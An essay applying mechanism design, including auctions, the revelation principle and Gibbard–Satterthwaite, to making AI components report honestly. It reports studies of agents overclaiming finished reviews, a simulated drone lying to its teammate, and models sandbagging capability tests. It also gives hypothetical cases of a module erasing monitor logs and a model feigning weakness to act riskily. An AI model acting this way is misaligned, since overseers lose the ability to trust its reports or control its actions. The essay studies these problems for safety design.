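# Making honesty a dominant strategy for the components of an AI system

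## The question and its terms

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works out rules that would produce it. Suppose a city has one market stall and wants it to go to the trader who values it most. Only the traders know what the stall is worth to them, and each wants to pay as little as possible. The city can set rules for what each trader may say, who gets the stall, and who pays what. Some rules reward a trader for lying. The best rules make honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each trader does at least as well by telling the truth as by doing anything else, whatever the other traders do.

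The same problem comes up inside AI systems, because engineers now build many of them from parts that report to one another. One module bids for control of the next step, another reports a probability, and a monitor describes what some other part is doing. The engineers write the rules for these reports, and they often train the parts as well, whereas an auctioneer cannot train the bidders. The question is whether engineers can choose rules and rewards under which truthful reporting is each part's best move whatever the other parts do. Economists have proved a good deal about when such rules exist, and some of their results are discouraging. But they had people and firms in mind, so it takes some care to work out which results apply to trained software.

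### What a component is

Here, a component is any part of an AI system that receives information of its own and passes on a report or an action. Components vary widely in size, and the idea of incentives fits some better than others.

The smallest candidates are attention heads. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, each layer contains several heads, and each head picks out information from the text so far and adds its result to a stream that all of them share. All the heads are trained to reduce a single loss, the error in predicting the next word. Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, nevertheless treat the heads as players. They give each head its own objective to minimize, made up of a fixed share of the common error plus a penalty on the size of its own weights. Any change to one head that lowers its own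 objective therefore also lowers a single quantity common to all the heads (game theorists call this a potential game). The heads can still settle into a poor arrangement, in which they duplicate each other's work or make errors that accumulate, because the loss doesn't penalize either separately. Adding such a penalty improved scores on hallucination benchmarks by about 8% on average. This result concerns waste much more than honesty, because a head has so little at stake apart from the common error that it would gain almost nothing by misleading another. The same is true of the "experts" among which some networks divide their input, as long as they are all trained on one loss.

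In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) build an agent out of modules, each with a rule for bidding and an operation that turns the present state of the environment into the next one. Each module learns to raise its own profit from the auctions it enters. In an ordinary network, as they point out, one global optimisation problem couples all the weights, and no part has a local problem to solve. Here each module has its own problem, and it might increase its profit by bidding falsely.

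The largest components are whole language models with separate roles. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) define each agent by its model, the role in its instructions, its tools, its links to other agents and its first tasks. Their basic team has one project manager and eight coders. The agents don't share reasoning or chat history, so they learn about each other's work only through messages and files. Although all nine run on the same model, each has private information in the economist's sense. It is much less clear than for a bidding module what such an agent's reward is, or whether it has preferences at all.

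### Why anyone would want honest parts

Reports from AI agents are often false, and a system that acts on them inherits the error. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files, then compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. When the researchers required six of the models to hand parts of the job to subagents, which report back to the main agent, more files were read. But the main agent hid the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model.

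The scenarios were deliberately demanding, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday work. They also don't show where the fault lay, because the researchers judged only the final report and a false claim could have entered at either level. But Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

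In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one component plainly passes falsehoods to another. Two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells hold values from −1 to 2. The first drone sees the whole map and receives the list of target cells. The second sees neither and chooses a cell based on what the first tells it. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight trials, the first drone gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, mostly by swapping 1s and 2s, so that the second drone picked a mediocre cell and left a better one free. The instruction to maximise its own score was apparently enough to produce false reports, even though it ranked second. The first drone faced no penalty for a false report and the second could not check one, which is roughly the situation that mechanism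 design tries to repair.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a mind is made of many parts is much older than these systems. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces its best-known version to conversations between Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s. They and their students had built a robot with a camera and a hand to copy structures made of children's blocks, and had found that no single method for seeing ever worked well alone. Minsky concluded that "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself" (*Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, 1986).

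Minsky was interested early on in communication among the parts, which is the subject of *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (Minsky, 1977). Honesty would not naturally come up, because his agents are on the scale of a subroutine, where lying would serve no purpose. By Singh's account, Minsky and Papert thought the agents too simple to understand most of one another's languages, and most messages too complicated to circulate freely among them.

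Economists study agents who can often gain by lying, but at first they ignored this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, describes early work that compared institutions by how much information and computation they needed, without considering incentives. Leonid Hurwicz added incentives in 1972 with his notion of incentive compatibility.

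Chang and colleagues join the two traditions by pairing an epigraph from Minsky with an auction from economics. They hope that, under the right rules of exchange, modules that each pursue a local reward will together solve the global problem without being trained directly on a central objective. The same hope motivates most of the work on incentives inside AI systems.

### Types, reports and rules

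A component's *type* is whatever it privately has: its information, its preferences and, in some models, its capabilities. Its *report* is what it passes on, which may or may not match. An *outcome rule* turns the whole collection of reports into an outcome. A *transfer* is a reward or charge on top of what the component already gets from that outcome, and it plays the part that money plays in an auction. The outcome rule and the transfers together make up the *mechanism*. In the simplest case a component's payoff is

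u = v(x, t) + p

where x is the outcome, t the component's type, v the value of that outcome to a component of that type, and p the transfer (negative if it is a charge).

Under this definition, an honest report is one that equals the type. Honesty therefore depends on whether a component accurately passes on the information it has, not on whether that information is correct. For example, a monitor that misreads a log and reports its misreading is honest, even though its report is wrong.

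An outcome rule can create a reason to lie even when it looks fair. David Poole and Alan Mackworth give an example in the *Mechanism Design* section of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Three people must agree on a day to meet, and a scheduler picks the day with the highest total of stated values.

| Day | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Worth to Cory | Total |
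|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 |

If everyone is truthful, the meeting falls on Tuesday, which Alice values at 8. If she claims that Tuesday is worth only 2 to her, its total drops to 13, Wednesday wins, and she gets a day worth 10 to her. The group's true total is then 16 instead of 19. Because there are no transfers, Alice pays nothing for changing the result in her favor.

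### One auction in full

For example, three modules might compete to control the next step of a task. Control is worth 0.8 units of reward to the first, 0.6 to the second and 0.4 to the third. The system runs a second-price auction, in which each module submits one bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Losers pay nothing.

If all three bid their true values, the first module wins, pays 0.6 and gains 0.2, and the others gain nothing. If the second module bids 0.9 instead, it wins but pays the first module's bid of 0.8 for something worth 0.6 to it, so it loses 0.2. If the first module bids 0.5 to try to lower the price, the second module wins and the first misses out on its gain of 0.2. If the first module bids 0.7, it still wins and still pays 0.6. A module can't lower the price it pays by underbidding, because another module's bid sets that price.

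In general, let v be what control is worth to a module, and let b be the highest bid among the other modules. The module's bid determines whether it wins, but if it wins, it pays b whatever it bid. Winning is therefore worth v − b and losing is worth 0, so the most the module can get is the larger of the two.

- If v is greater than b, winning is better. A truthful bid wins. Any other bid above b gives the same gain, and any bid below b gives that gain up.
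- If v is less than b, losing is better. A truthful bid loses and gets 0. Any bid above b wins at a loss.
- If v equals b, winning and losing are both worth 0 and the bid makes no difference.

A truthful bid therefore gets the best available result for every b, whether the other modules are honest, mistaken, half trained or bidding at random. If this holds for every participant, game theorists call the mechanism *strategy-proof*, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

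"At least as well" allows ties. If the third module lies and bids 0.7, it still loses and still gets zero, but the first module's price rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The third module neither gains nor loses by this lie, but it would gain if its reward went up whenever the first module's went down. Poole and Mackworth's textbook therefore assumes that agents care only about their own utility when it states the truthfulness result for the wider family of mechanisms that includes this auction. The proof also assumes that each module knows its own value, that the charge is actually subtracted from what the module is maximising, and that there is only one auction, so no module bids with later ones in mind.

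### Weaker guarantees

Dominance is the strongest guarantee available, but designers often have to settle for a weaker one. Each weaker guarantee depends to some extent on what a component believes about the rest of the system.

A component with a dominant strategy does not need any beliefs about the other components. The lecture notes *Bayesian Games* define a dominant strategy as one that is optimal regardless of both the other players' actions and their types. This makes dominant strategies especially attractive for AI components. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) write that present AI agents may lack sophisticated beliefs about what other agents believe, but that nobody knows whether they do. With a strategy-proof mechanism, the designer does not need to settle that question.

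The next weaker standard is *ex post equilibrium*, in which truthful reporting is a component's best choice as long as the others report truthfully, whatever their types are. It differs from dominance when one component's information affects what an outcome is worth to another. Suppose the value of control to a planner depends on how clear the road is, which only a map reader observes, and the mechanism calculates the planner's value and price from both reports. If the map reader misreports, a truthful planner can win control at a price above what control is worth to it. Truthful reporting is still the planner's best choice when the map reader reports truthfully, whatever the road is like.

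*Bayesian incentive compatibility* requires more. A component must believe that the others report truthfully and must also have beliefs about how likely their various types are, since truth is now best only on average. Suppose the winner among the three modules instead pays two-thirds of its own bid. If each module believes that the other two values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, truth is its best report on average. (A module with value v that reports r wins with probability r² and gains v − 2r/3 when it does, and r²(v − 2r/3) is highest at r = v.) But this guarantee can fail if a module's beliefs change. If the first module, whose value is 0.8, learns that the others' values are 0.6 and 0.4, it pays 0.53 and gains 0.27 by reporting truthfully. It would also win by reporting just above 0.6, and would then pay about 0.40 and gain almost 0.40.

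The weakest concept is plain *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no component gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Each component must correctly predict what the others will do, and their behaviour need not be truthful. Bayesian incentive compatibility is the special case in which the strategies are honest and the payoffs are averaged over unknown types. Boutilier (2014) explains in *CSC 2534 Lecture Slides* that players in this case need beliefs about each other's types as well as predictions about strategies. Showing that some desirable behaviour is a Nash equilibrium is therefore a fairly weak result, since there may be other equilibria and the components may not find the good one.

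### Honest, obedient and well-meaning

A strategy-proof mechanism gets true reports, but it doesn't make a component's aims good. Suppose control is worth 0.8 to the first module because it could then erase the logs that a monitor reads. The second-price auction works as designed, and the module bids its true value of 0.8, wins, pays 0.6 and erases the logs. The proof doesn't depend on why a component values an outcome, so it holds for bad aims as well as good ones.

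A mechanism may also require *obedience*, which means that the agent carries out the action the mechanism recommends after the report. Bergemann and colleagues include this requirement in their model of AI agents. An agent's type in the model consists of its preferences, which they identify with its alignment, and its capability, which covers the actions it can take and the information it can get. The agent reports a type, the mechanism recommends a plan, the agent privately observes something more about the world, and then it acts. Rewards can depend on both the report and the action. The designer has to rule out lying, disobeying, and doing both together, which they call a double deviation. For example, an agent might pretend to be less capable than it is, receive the looser treatment meant for weak systems, and then do something dangerous. Checking for lying and disobedience separately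 would miss this, because a lie that gains the agent nothing by itself may let it gain by disobeying. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) also separates the agent's strategy for reporting from its strategy for acting afterwards, and calls an equilibrium "truthful and obedient" only if it is both.

An honest report's value to the designer can depend on the reporter's aims. In one application by Bergemann and colleagues, the designer tests a model and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable models are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if it observed both capability and bias directly. If more capable models are more biased, the best policy is to offer every model the same set of permitted actions. Honesty is then easy to get but useless to the designer, because the report doesn't affect which actions are permitted.

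Obedient, well-meaning components can also produce a bad result. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their agents a shared goal, with no adversaries or conflicting interests, and had them build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, programs built by teams caught sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. (For the two weaker models in the study, the gap was about 5 points or less.) Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned subtasks and checked less often whether the finished program was safe. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write out the safety requirements beforehand. The study measured safety and not honesty, so it doesn't show whether the coders' reports were accurate. But rewarding accurate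 reports would not obviously have led anyone to check the whole program's safety when nobody was assigned to do it.

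## The revelation principle and what it assumes

Instead of a second-price auction, an engineer could write rules with several rounds of bidding, rules that accept only vague messages, or rules that correct for the exaggeration expected from components. The *revelation principle* is the theorem that, under certain premises, no such rules can get results that an honest system can't. It concerns *direct mechanisms*, in which each component reports its type, and it has two forms.

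- In the dominant-strategy form, suppose some mechanism produces the wanted outcome, for every combination of types, when each component plays a dominant strategy. Then a direct mechanism produces the same outcomes, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in it.
- In the Bayesian form, suppose instead that each component's strategy is only its best on average, given its beliefs about the others' types and how they play. Then a direct mechanism produces the same outcomes, and truthful reporting is Bayesian incentive compatible.

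Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, and several economists independently extended it to the Bayesian case. Roger Myerson stated its most general form in papers of 1979, 1982 and 1986, which also cover hidden actions and mechanisms with several stages.

### The proof

Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, proves both forms by simulation. The new mechanism asks the components for their types and then plays the old mechanism on their behalf, using each one's old strategy. Let sᵢ(tᵢ) be the message that component i sends in the old mechanism when its type is tᵢ, and let g be the old outcome rule. The new outcome rule is

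f(t₁, …, tₙ) = g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)).

Suppose component i has type tᵢ but reports some other type t′. The new mechanism then sends sᵢ(t′) for it in the old one, instead of sᵢ(tᵢ). The component gains nothing from this lie, because sᵢ(tᵢ) was already its best message in the old mechanism, whatever the others sent. The argument for the Bayesian form is the same, except that sᵢ(tᵢ) is the best message on average, given how the others play.

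For example, suppose three modules bid for control, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the modules have the same beliefs as in the previous section's two-thirds example, it is an equilibrium for each to bid two-thirds of its value. To make this auction honest, the system can ask each module for its value and bid two-thirds of that on its behalf. This gives the rule in that example, and the same module wins and pays the same price as before. But the honest version is no more robust than the original auction, because both depend on what the modules believe.

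### What follows and what doesn't

The principle is mostly useful for narrowing a search. An engineer who wants to know what self-interested components can achieve needs to consider only truthful direct mechanisms, since every other mechanism has an equivalent among them. A single profitable lie can therefore show that no mechanism achieves a given goal. In the scheduling example, Alice gained by understating the value of Tuesday when the scheduler picked the day with the highest total, so no rules without transfers can always select that day through dominant strategies, even if they involve votes, negotiation or many rounds of messages.

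The revelation principle gives only a necessary condition for reaching a goal, but people often take it for a sufficient one. *A Revelation Principle* (1993), by one of the several economists who discovered it, criticizes this misreading. The principle turns a mechanism that already works into an honest one, but it doesn't supply that mechanism.

The revelation principle also doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example with two agents, each with a private type of 0 or 1. Each agent loses 1 if exactly one of them lies, and nothing otherwise. Honesty is then an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but so is joint lying, which is worse for the designer. An indirect mechanism can do better by offering a third message. Whitmeyer sets the payoffs so that the third message is always better for an agent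 than lying, and telling the truth is better than the third message once nobody lies. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and no direct mechanism does as well. Whitmeyer concludes that the principle holds in every setting only for a designer who assumes that the agents will play whichever equilibrium the designer likes best.

Transfers can fix this in some settings. Whitmeyer shows that the designer can adjust them so that honest reporting is the only equilibrium, while losing almost nothing. This requires that the agents' types are independent, that no agent's information affects what an outcome is worth to another, and that transfers add directly to payoffs. The adjustments average zero for any agent while the others are honest. But the designer has to know how likely each type is, and the adjustments may have to be very large.

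The honest equivalent may also need a tool that the real system lacks. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies systems that score an agent's report and also use it to decide whether to approve something the agent wants. Agents in these systems inflate their reports. As the principle requires, an honest mechanism with the same outcomes exists, but it has to charge the agent for approval, which these systems don't do. Without that charge, the only honest rules are those that ignore the report. The paper finds that the lack of a charge reduces truthfulness but not welfare, so it may not matter to a designer who cares only about the final decisions, though it would matter to an engineer who wants to read the reports.

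### Promises the designer has to keep

In the simulation, a component reports its exact type and relies on the mechanism to use it only as announced. A module that reports a value of 0.8 in the auction above expects to pay 0.53. If the system can reset the price after receiving the report, it can charge 0.8, and a module that foresees this will understate its value. A vague message may then work better than an exact one, because it gives the designer less information to exploit. *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action* (2020) credits Bester and Strausz with the point that the principle may fail when commitment is imperfect, and Epstein and Peters with a separate failure when several designers compete.

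This kind of commitment is reliable within a single run of the software, because a program that charges two-thirds of the report will go on doing so. It is much weaker across versions, because engineers read what components report and then retrain the components or rewrite the rules. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer commits, and leave for later work the case where the designer revises the mechanism after seeing what agents have done. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* lets the rules respond to an agent's history, but it also assumes that the designer commits in advance to how they will respond.

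### Claims that a component can't make

The proof also requires that every component be able to send every message. A language model can type any claim, but it may not be able to back the claim up by passing a test or producing a log. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) works out when the principle still holds under such restrictions. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) reproduces Green and Laffont's counterexample, which has three types and two outcomes. In the version below, the types are modules that want access to a tool, and every module prefers full access to limited access.

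| Module | Can claim to be | Should get |
|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | Limited access |
| B | B or C | Full access |
| C | C | Full access |

The engineer can reach this goal by giving full access only to modules that claim to be C. A can't make that claim, so it gets limited access. B and C both make it and get full access, though B's claim is false. No honest direct mechanism can do the same, because it would have to give full access to any module that claims to be B, and A would then claim to be B.

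The simulation fails because a mechanism that plays B's old strategy sends the message "C" for anyone who reports B. By reporting B, A benefits from a message it could never have sent itself. Green and Laffont exclude such cases with the nested range condition, which requires that if A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

Strausz argues that the principle fails here only because of how Green and Laffont define an outcome. If showing evidence counts as part of the outcome, each module can first state its type freely, and the mechanism can then tell it which evidence to show. B reports that it is B, the mechanism asks it for C's evidence, and B gets full access. A can't produce that evidence, so it gains nothing by claiming to be B. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) also argues that evidence fits within Myerson's 1982 formulation, whatever it costs to produce.

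This repair gives honest reports, but it doesn't make the search for the best mechanism much easier, because the designer still has to work out which evidence to request from each type. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that when claims are partly verifiable and the principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard (no known polynomial-time algorithm solves every case), even with only two outcomes and types that all have the same preferences.

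### Lies that cost something

Often a component can lie, but only by spending effort or losing reward. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) gives conditions under which the principle still holds in such cases. An example in Kephart's 2017 thesis of the same title shows how it can fail. Pam is selling Beth a crate of produce, and Beth wants to accept it if it is fresh or decent and reject it if it is rotten. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. She can use dyes and scents to make a decent crate look fresh or a rotten one look decent, each at a cost of 10, or to make a rotten one look fresh at a cost of 30.

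If Beth accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent, and Beth will buy it. Beth should instead accept only crates that look fresh. Pam then spends 10 to make a decent crate look fresh and still gains 10, but she doesn't disguise a rotten one because that would cost more than the sale is worth. Beth ends up buying the fresh and decent crates and no rotten ones, which is exactly what she wants, because Pam disguises the decent crates. If accepting and rejecting are the only outcomes, no honest mechanism can match this result.

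However, Beth could pay Pam to be honest. If she accepts crates that look fresh or decent and pays Pam 10 for each crate that looks rotten, Pam no longer gains by disguising rotten ones. But this doesn't always work. Suppose a sale is worth 25 to Pam when the crate is rotten and 12 when it is decent. To stop Pam from disguising rotten crates, Beth would have to pay at least 15 more for an openly rotten crate than for a decent one. But if the difference is more than 12, Pam would pass off decent crates as rotten, which costs her nothing. The untruthful mechanism still works at these values.

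When transfers are available, Kephart's condition is close to the triangle inequality. For any types a and b and any report x, the cost to a of imitating x directly must not exceed the cost to a of imitating b plus the cost to b of imitating x. The exception is when no chain of possible lies leads from b back to a. Here the inequality fails, because the direct lie from rotten to fresh costs 30 and the two shorter lies cost 20 in total.

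This matters for trained components because engineers often choose the penalty for a false report. A fixed penalty for every lie meets the condition, and so does one proportional to the size of the lie. A penalty proportional to the square of the error, which is common in machine learning, doesn't. It gives a lie of size 2 a penalty of 4, but two lies of size 1 a total penalty of only 2. With a squared penalty, an engineer can't assume that no dishonest system does better than the best honest one.

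### Components that can't find the best lie

So far we have assumed that every component can work out its best strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) questioned the revelation principle on this point in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, and Conitzer's thesis includes a construction in which honest rules do worse.

A system has to choose k points from a network. A set of points is *unlinked* if no two of them are connected. The first component may have a favourite set of k points, which it values at 3 or 4, and it values any other set at most at 1. If it has no favourite, it gets 1 from any unlinked set and 0 from any other. The second component reports nothing, and gets 2 from any set that contains a link and 0 from any unlinked set. There are no transfers and no randomness.

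The best honest mechanism gives the first component its favourite set. If the component has no favourite, the mechanism must find an unlinked set, if one exists, for a total value of 1. If it didn't, the component would falsely name an unlinked set as its favourite and so obtain it. But finding an unlinked set is NP-complete, so the system may be unable to run the mechanism on a large network.

Suppose the system instead picks a set with a link whenever the first component reports no favourite. This is easy to compute and gives a total of 2. The component could still gain by naming an unlinked set as its favourite, but it would have to find one first. The total is 1 if it succeeds, the same as under the best honest mechanism, and 2 if it fails. The untruthful rules therefore never do worse than that mechanism and sometimes do better.

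Conitzer's hardness result covers the worst case, and an actual network might be easy to search. The component's honesty also depends entirely on its inability to find the lie. This is an awkward thing to rely on while engineers are making components more capable, though if the component does find the lie, the system here is no worse off than under the honest rules.

The premise also fails for other kinds of agents. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) shows that both forms of the principle can fail when agents don't maximise expected payoff but follow prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people distort probabilities. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, prove an impossibility result for truthful revelation among agents that have to work out their own preferences. A planning module that has to run a compute-intensive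 search to learn what control is worth to it is such an agent.

### Capabilities that can be hidden but not faked

Bergemann and colleagues build their theory of AI agents on partly verifiable claims, and find a case where the principle holds. They write an agent's type as

t = (A, u, h, π)

where A is the set of actions it can take, u is its payoff from each action in each state of the world, h is its belief about the state, and π is its source of information, which determines how likely each signal is in each state. Their main model has only one agent. The dominant-strategy and Bayesian forms then coincide, as Conitzer notes of such cases, because there are no other reports to predict. (They extend the model to several agents, which the designer can score on their reports about one another, reward jointly, or put under a weaker monitor.)

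A *verification order* ranks one type at least as high as another if it can pass every test that the other can pass. An agent can claim to be any type ranked at or below its own. In the leading case, the higher type can take every action that the lower one can and has information that is at least as good. For example, a model can hide its ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability.

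This order is transitive, so it satisfies Green and Laffont's condition and the simulation works. An agent that can claim to be some type can also send any message that type could have sent in the old mechanism, so the old equilibrium already made the lie unprofitable. In the example of the three modules, transitivity would let A claim to be C, and then no mechanism could have given A limited access.

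The assumption that nobody can fake a capability is reasonable but not always true. A model that has seen a test's answers, or that exploits a flaw in the grading, can pass without having the skill. The order also protects only claims about capability. A model can claim any aims unless some test can distinguish good aims from a good imitation of them.

The mechanism also has to prevent double deviations, in which a model lies and then disobeys. Suppose a strong model gets 2 from a careful action and 5 from a risky one. If a model reports being strong, the system tells it to take the careful action and blocks the risky one. If a model reports being weak, the system tells it to do a simple task, which is worth 1 to a strong model, and doesn't block the risky action, since a weak model couldn't take it anyway. A strong model gains nothing by lying and then obeying, because it gets 1 instead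 of 2, and it can't take the risky action after an honest report. But if it lies and then takes the risky action, it gets 5. Blocking the risky action after every report prevents this and doesn't make a weak model worse off.

### What rewards can and can't correct

Bergemann and colleagues also work out exactly which behaviour a designer can obtain when rewards depend on the report and the action but not on the true state of the world. There are two conditions. The first concerns obedience, and for two signals s₁ and s₂, with prescribed actions a₁ and a₂, it is

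U(a₁, s₁) + U(a₂, s₂) ≥ U(a₂, s₁) + U(a₁, s₂)

where U is the agent's own expected payoff, before any reward. The agent must not prefer, in total, to swap the two actions. Rewards can't prevent a swap that it does prefer, because they attach to the actions. It takes the same two actions either way, so the rewards cancel out of the sum. With more signals, the same must hold when the actions move around any ring of signals.

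For example, an engineer wants a coding agent to patch a program when it sees a bug and to leave the program alone when it doesn't. Suppose one agent is lazy. Patching is worth 1 to it if there is a bug and 0 if there isn't, and leaving the program alone is always worth 3. The prescribed actions give it 1 + 3 = 4 and the swapped ones 3 + 0 = 3, so the condition holds, and an extra reward of between 2 and 3 for patching gets it to do what the engineer wants. A second agent prefers the reverse of what the engineer wants. It gets 1 from each prescribed action, 3 from leaving a bug alone and 2 from patching a sound program. No reward for patching can work on this agent, because the reward would need to be at least 2 to get bugs patched and at most −1 to keep sound programs untouched. The engineer would have to check whether there was a bug and reward the agent accordingly.

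The second condition makes the same comparison between types. Each type in a ring values the rewards meant for the next type at what it would get from its own best actions under them, obedient or not, so the condition covers double deviations. The types must not gain in total from each switching to the next type's rewards. The ring can include only claims that the agents are able to make. A weaker model can't imitate a strictly more capable one, so no ring can pass through both. In principle, then, a large enough reward for admitting to a capability always gets an honest report of it. For a finite number of types, a linear program can check in polynomial time whether rewards can support a given policy, but finding the best policy is harder.

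### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of their knowledge. They add that if developers repeatedly retrain or remove models they catch misbehaving, a model might come to sandbag without understanding its situation.

In the model, an AI agent has a capability c between 0 and 1 and can take any action up to c. The right action equals the state of the world, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees the state but prefers an action higher than the right one by its bias b. The designer sees only a test score, which the agent can set anywhere up to c, and caps the agent's actions based on that score. To keep the agent honest, the cap must never fall as the score rises, because otherwise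 a capable agent would score lower to get a higher cap.

If the designer knew c and b, the best cap would be the smaller of 1 − b and c. A cap binds only in the states above the cap minus b, and it does best when it equals the average of those states, which gives 1 − b. The table shows the best caps for two of the paper's examples, one in which bias falls with capability (b = 0.5 − 0.4c) and one in which it rises (b = 0.4c − 0.1).

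| Capability | Falling bias | Best cap | Rising bias | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

These caps explain the two results in the previous section. When bias falls as capability rises, the best caps rise too, so no agent gains by sandbagging and the designer can use the caps unchanged. When bias rises with capability, an agent with capability 1 would rather score 0.8 and get a cap of 0.78 than score 1 and get a cap of 0.70, so the designer has to set one cap for everyone. If capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the paper's formula gives a cap of about 0.75, which is too loose for the most capable agents and too tight for those at 0.8. If agents of middling capability are the most biased, the best policy treats a range of them alike but gives the most capable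 agents more freedom.

The negative result for rising bias assumes that the designer can offer agents only permissions. Under the paper's ring condition, a designer who could also reward high scores could keep the stricter cap on the most capable agents, because no weaker agent could claim their reward. The reward would have to be something the agent values, and large enough to make up for the lost freedom.

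A larger difficulty is that the designer in this model knows exactly how bias varies with capability, so the test score reveals the agent's aims as well as its skill. Developers don't know this relationship, and two equally capable AI systems can have quite different aims. A capability test can't distinguish such systems, even if both do their best on it.

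## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its premises

The revelation principle lets an engineer consider only rules under which components report their types honestly. But very few such rules exist if there are no transfers and the components might have any preferences at all.

Suppose five modules vote on whether the system should follow plan A, B or C. Each reports a ranking, the plan with the most first places wins, and ties go to the plan that comes first alphabetically. Two modules rank A first, two rank B first, and the fifth ranks C first, B second and A last. If they all report truthfully, A and B tie and A wins, which is the worst result for the fifth module. The fifth module does better by falsely ranking B first, because B then wins by three votes to two.

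Social choice theorists call this *manipulation*. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* explains that the word is a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences and doesn't imply bad intent. If each of the five modules is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, then in about 23% of cases at least one module can gain by lying.

### What the theorem states

Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, recounts that Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected in 1961 that every voting procedure sometimes rewards insincere votes. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that they were essentially right, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Their theorem concerns rules that meet three conditions:

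- The rule picks exactly one outcome from the components' rankings, without using chance.
- At least three outcomes are attainable, meaning that each of them wins under some combination of reports.
- The rule accepts every possible ranking from every component.

If such a rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship. One particular component always gets whichever attainable outcome it ranks first, and the other components' rankings make no difference. (The converse is easy. A dictator gets its favourite by telling the truth, and nobody else can change anything by lying.)

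The second condition concerns only outcomes that can win. If a rule lists ten plans on the ballot but always holds a majority vote between the same two, it has only two attainable outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### A proof for two modules

The following proof adapts one from Meir's *Manipulation and Strategic Voting* (2016) to two modules and three plans. Assume that the rule is strategy-proof, that each plan is attainable, and that the modules rank the plans without ties.

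*A winning plan keeps winning if it loses no ground.* Suppose plan X wins, and then one module changes its report but keeps every plan that was below X below X. If another plan Y now won, somebody would have a reason to lie. If the old ranking had Y above X, a module with the old ranking would gain by reporting the new one. If the old ranking had X above Y, then so does the new one, and a module with the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one. So X must still win. (Economists call this property monotonicity, and Maskin's work on Nash equilibrium relies on it too.)

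*A plan can't win if both modules rank the same other plan above it.* Suppose Y wins although both modules rank X above it. Now suppose both modules change their reports to rank X first, Y second and the remaining plan last. This moves no plan above Y, so Y still wins. But X is attainable, so some other pair of reports makes X win. Changing those reports to the same new ranking moves no plan above X, so X still wins. The same pair of reports can't have two winners, so Y could not have won under the original reports.

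*One module is a dictator.* The table follows a disagreement between the modules over A and B.

| Module 1 reports | Module 2 reports | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A, C | A or B (suppose A) |
| A, B, C | B, C, A | A |
| A first, the rest in either order | Anything | A |

In the first row, C can't win because both modules rank A above it. Suppose A wins. In the second row, module 2 has moved A to the bottom. C can't win there because both modules rank B above it. B can't win either, because then module 2 would gain by reporting B, C, A when its true ranking is B, A, C. So A wins even though module 2 ranks it last. Module 2 can't rank A any lower, so A wins whenever module 1 ranks it first.

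The same argument works for any two plans. Applied to C and B, it shows that either module 1 always gets C when it ranks C first, or module 2 always gets B when it ranks B first. The second is impossible, because module 1 might rank A first while module 2 ranks B first, and then both A and B would have to win. So module 1 always gets C when it ranks C first. Swapping B and C in this argument shows that module 1 also always gets B when it ranks B first.

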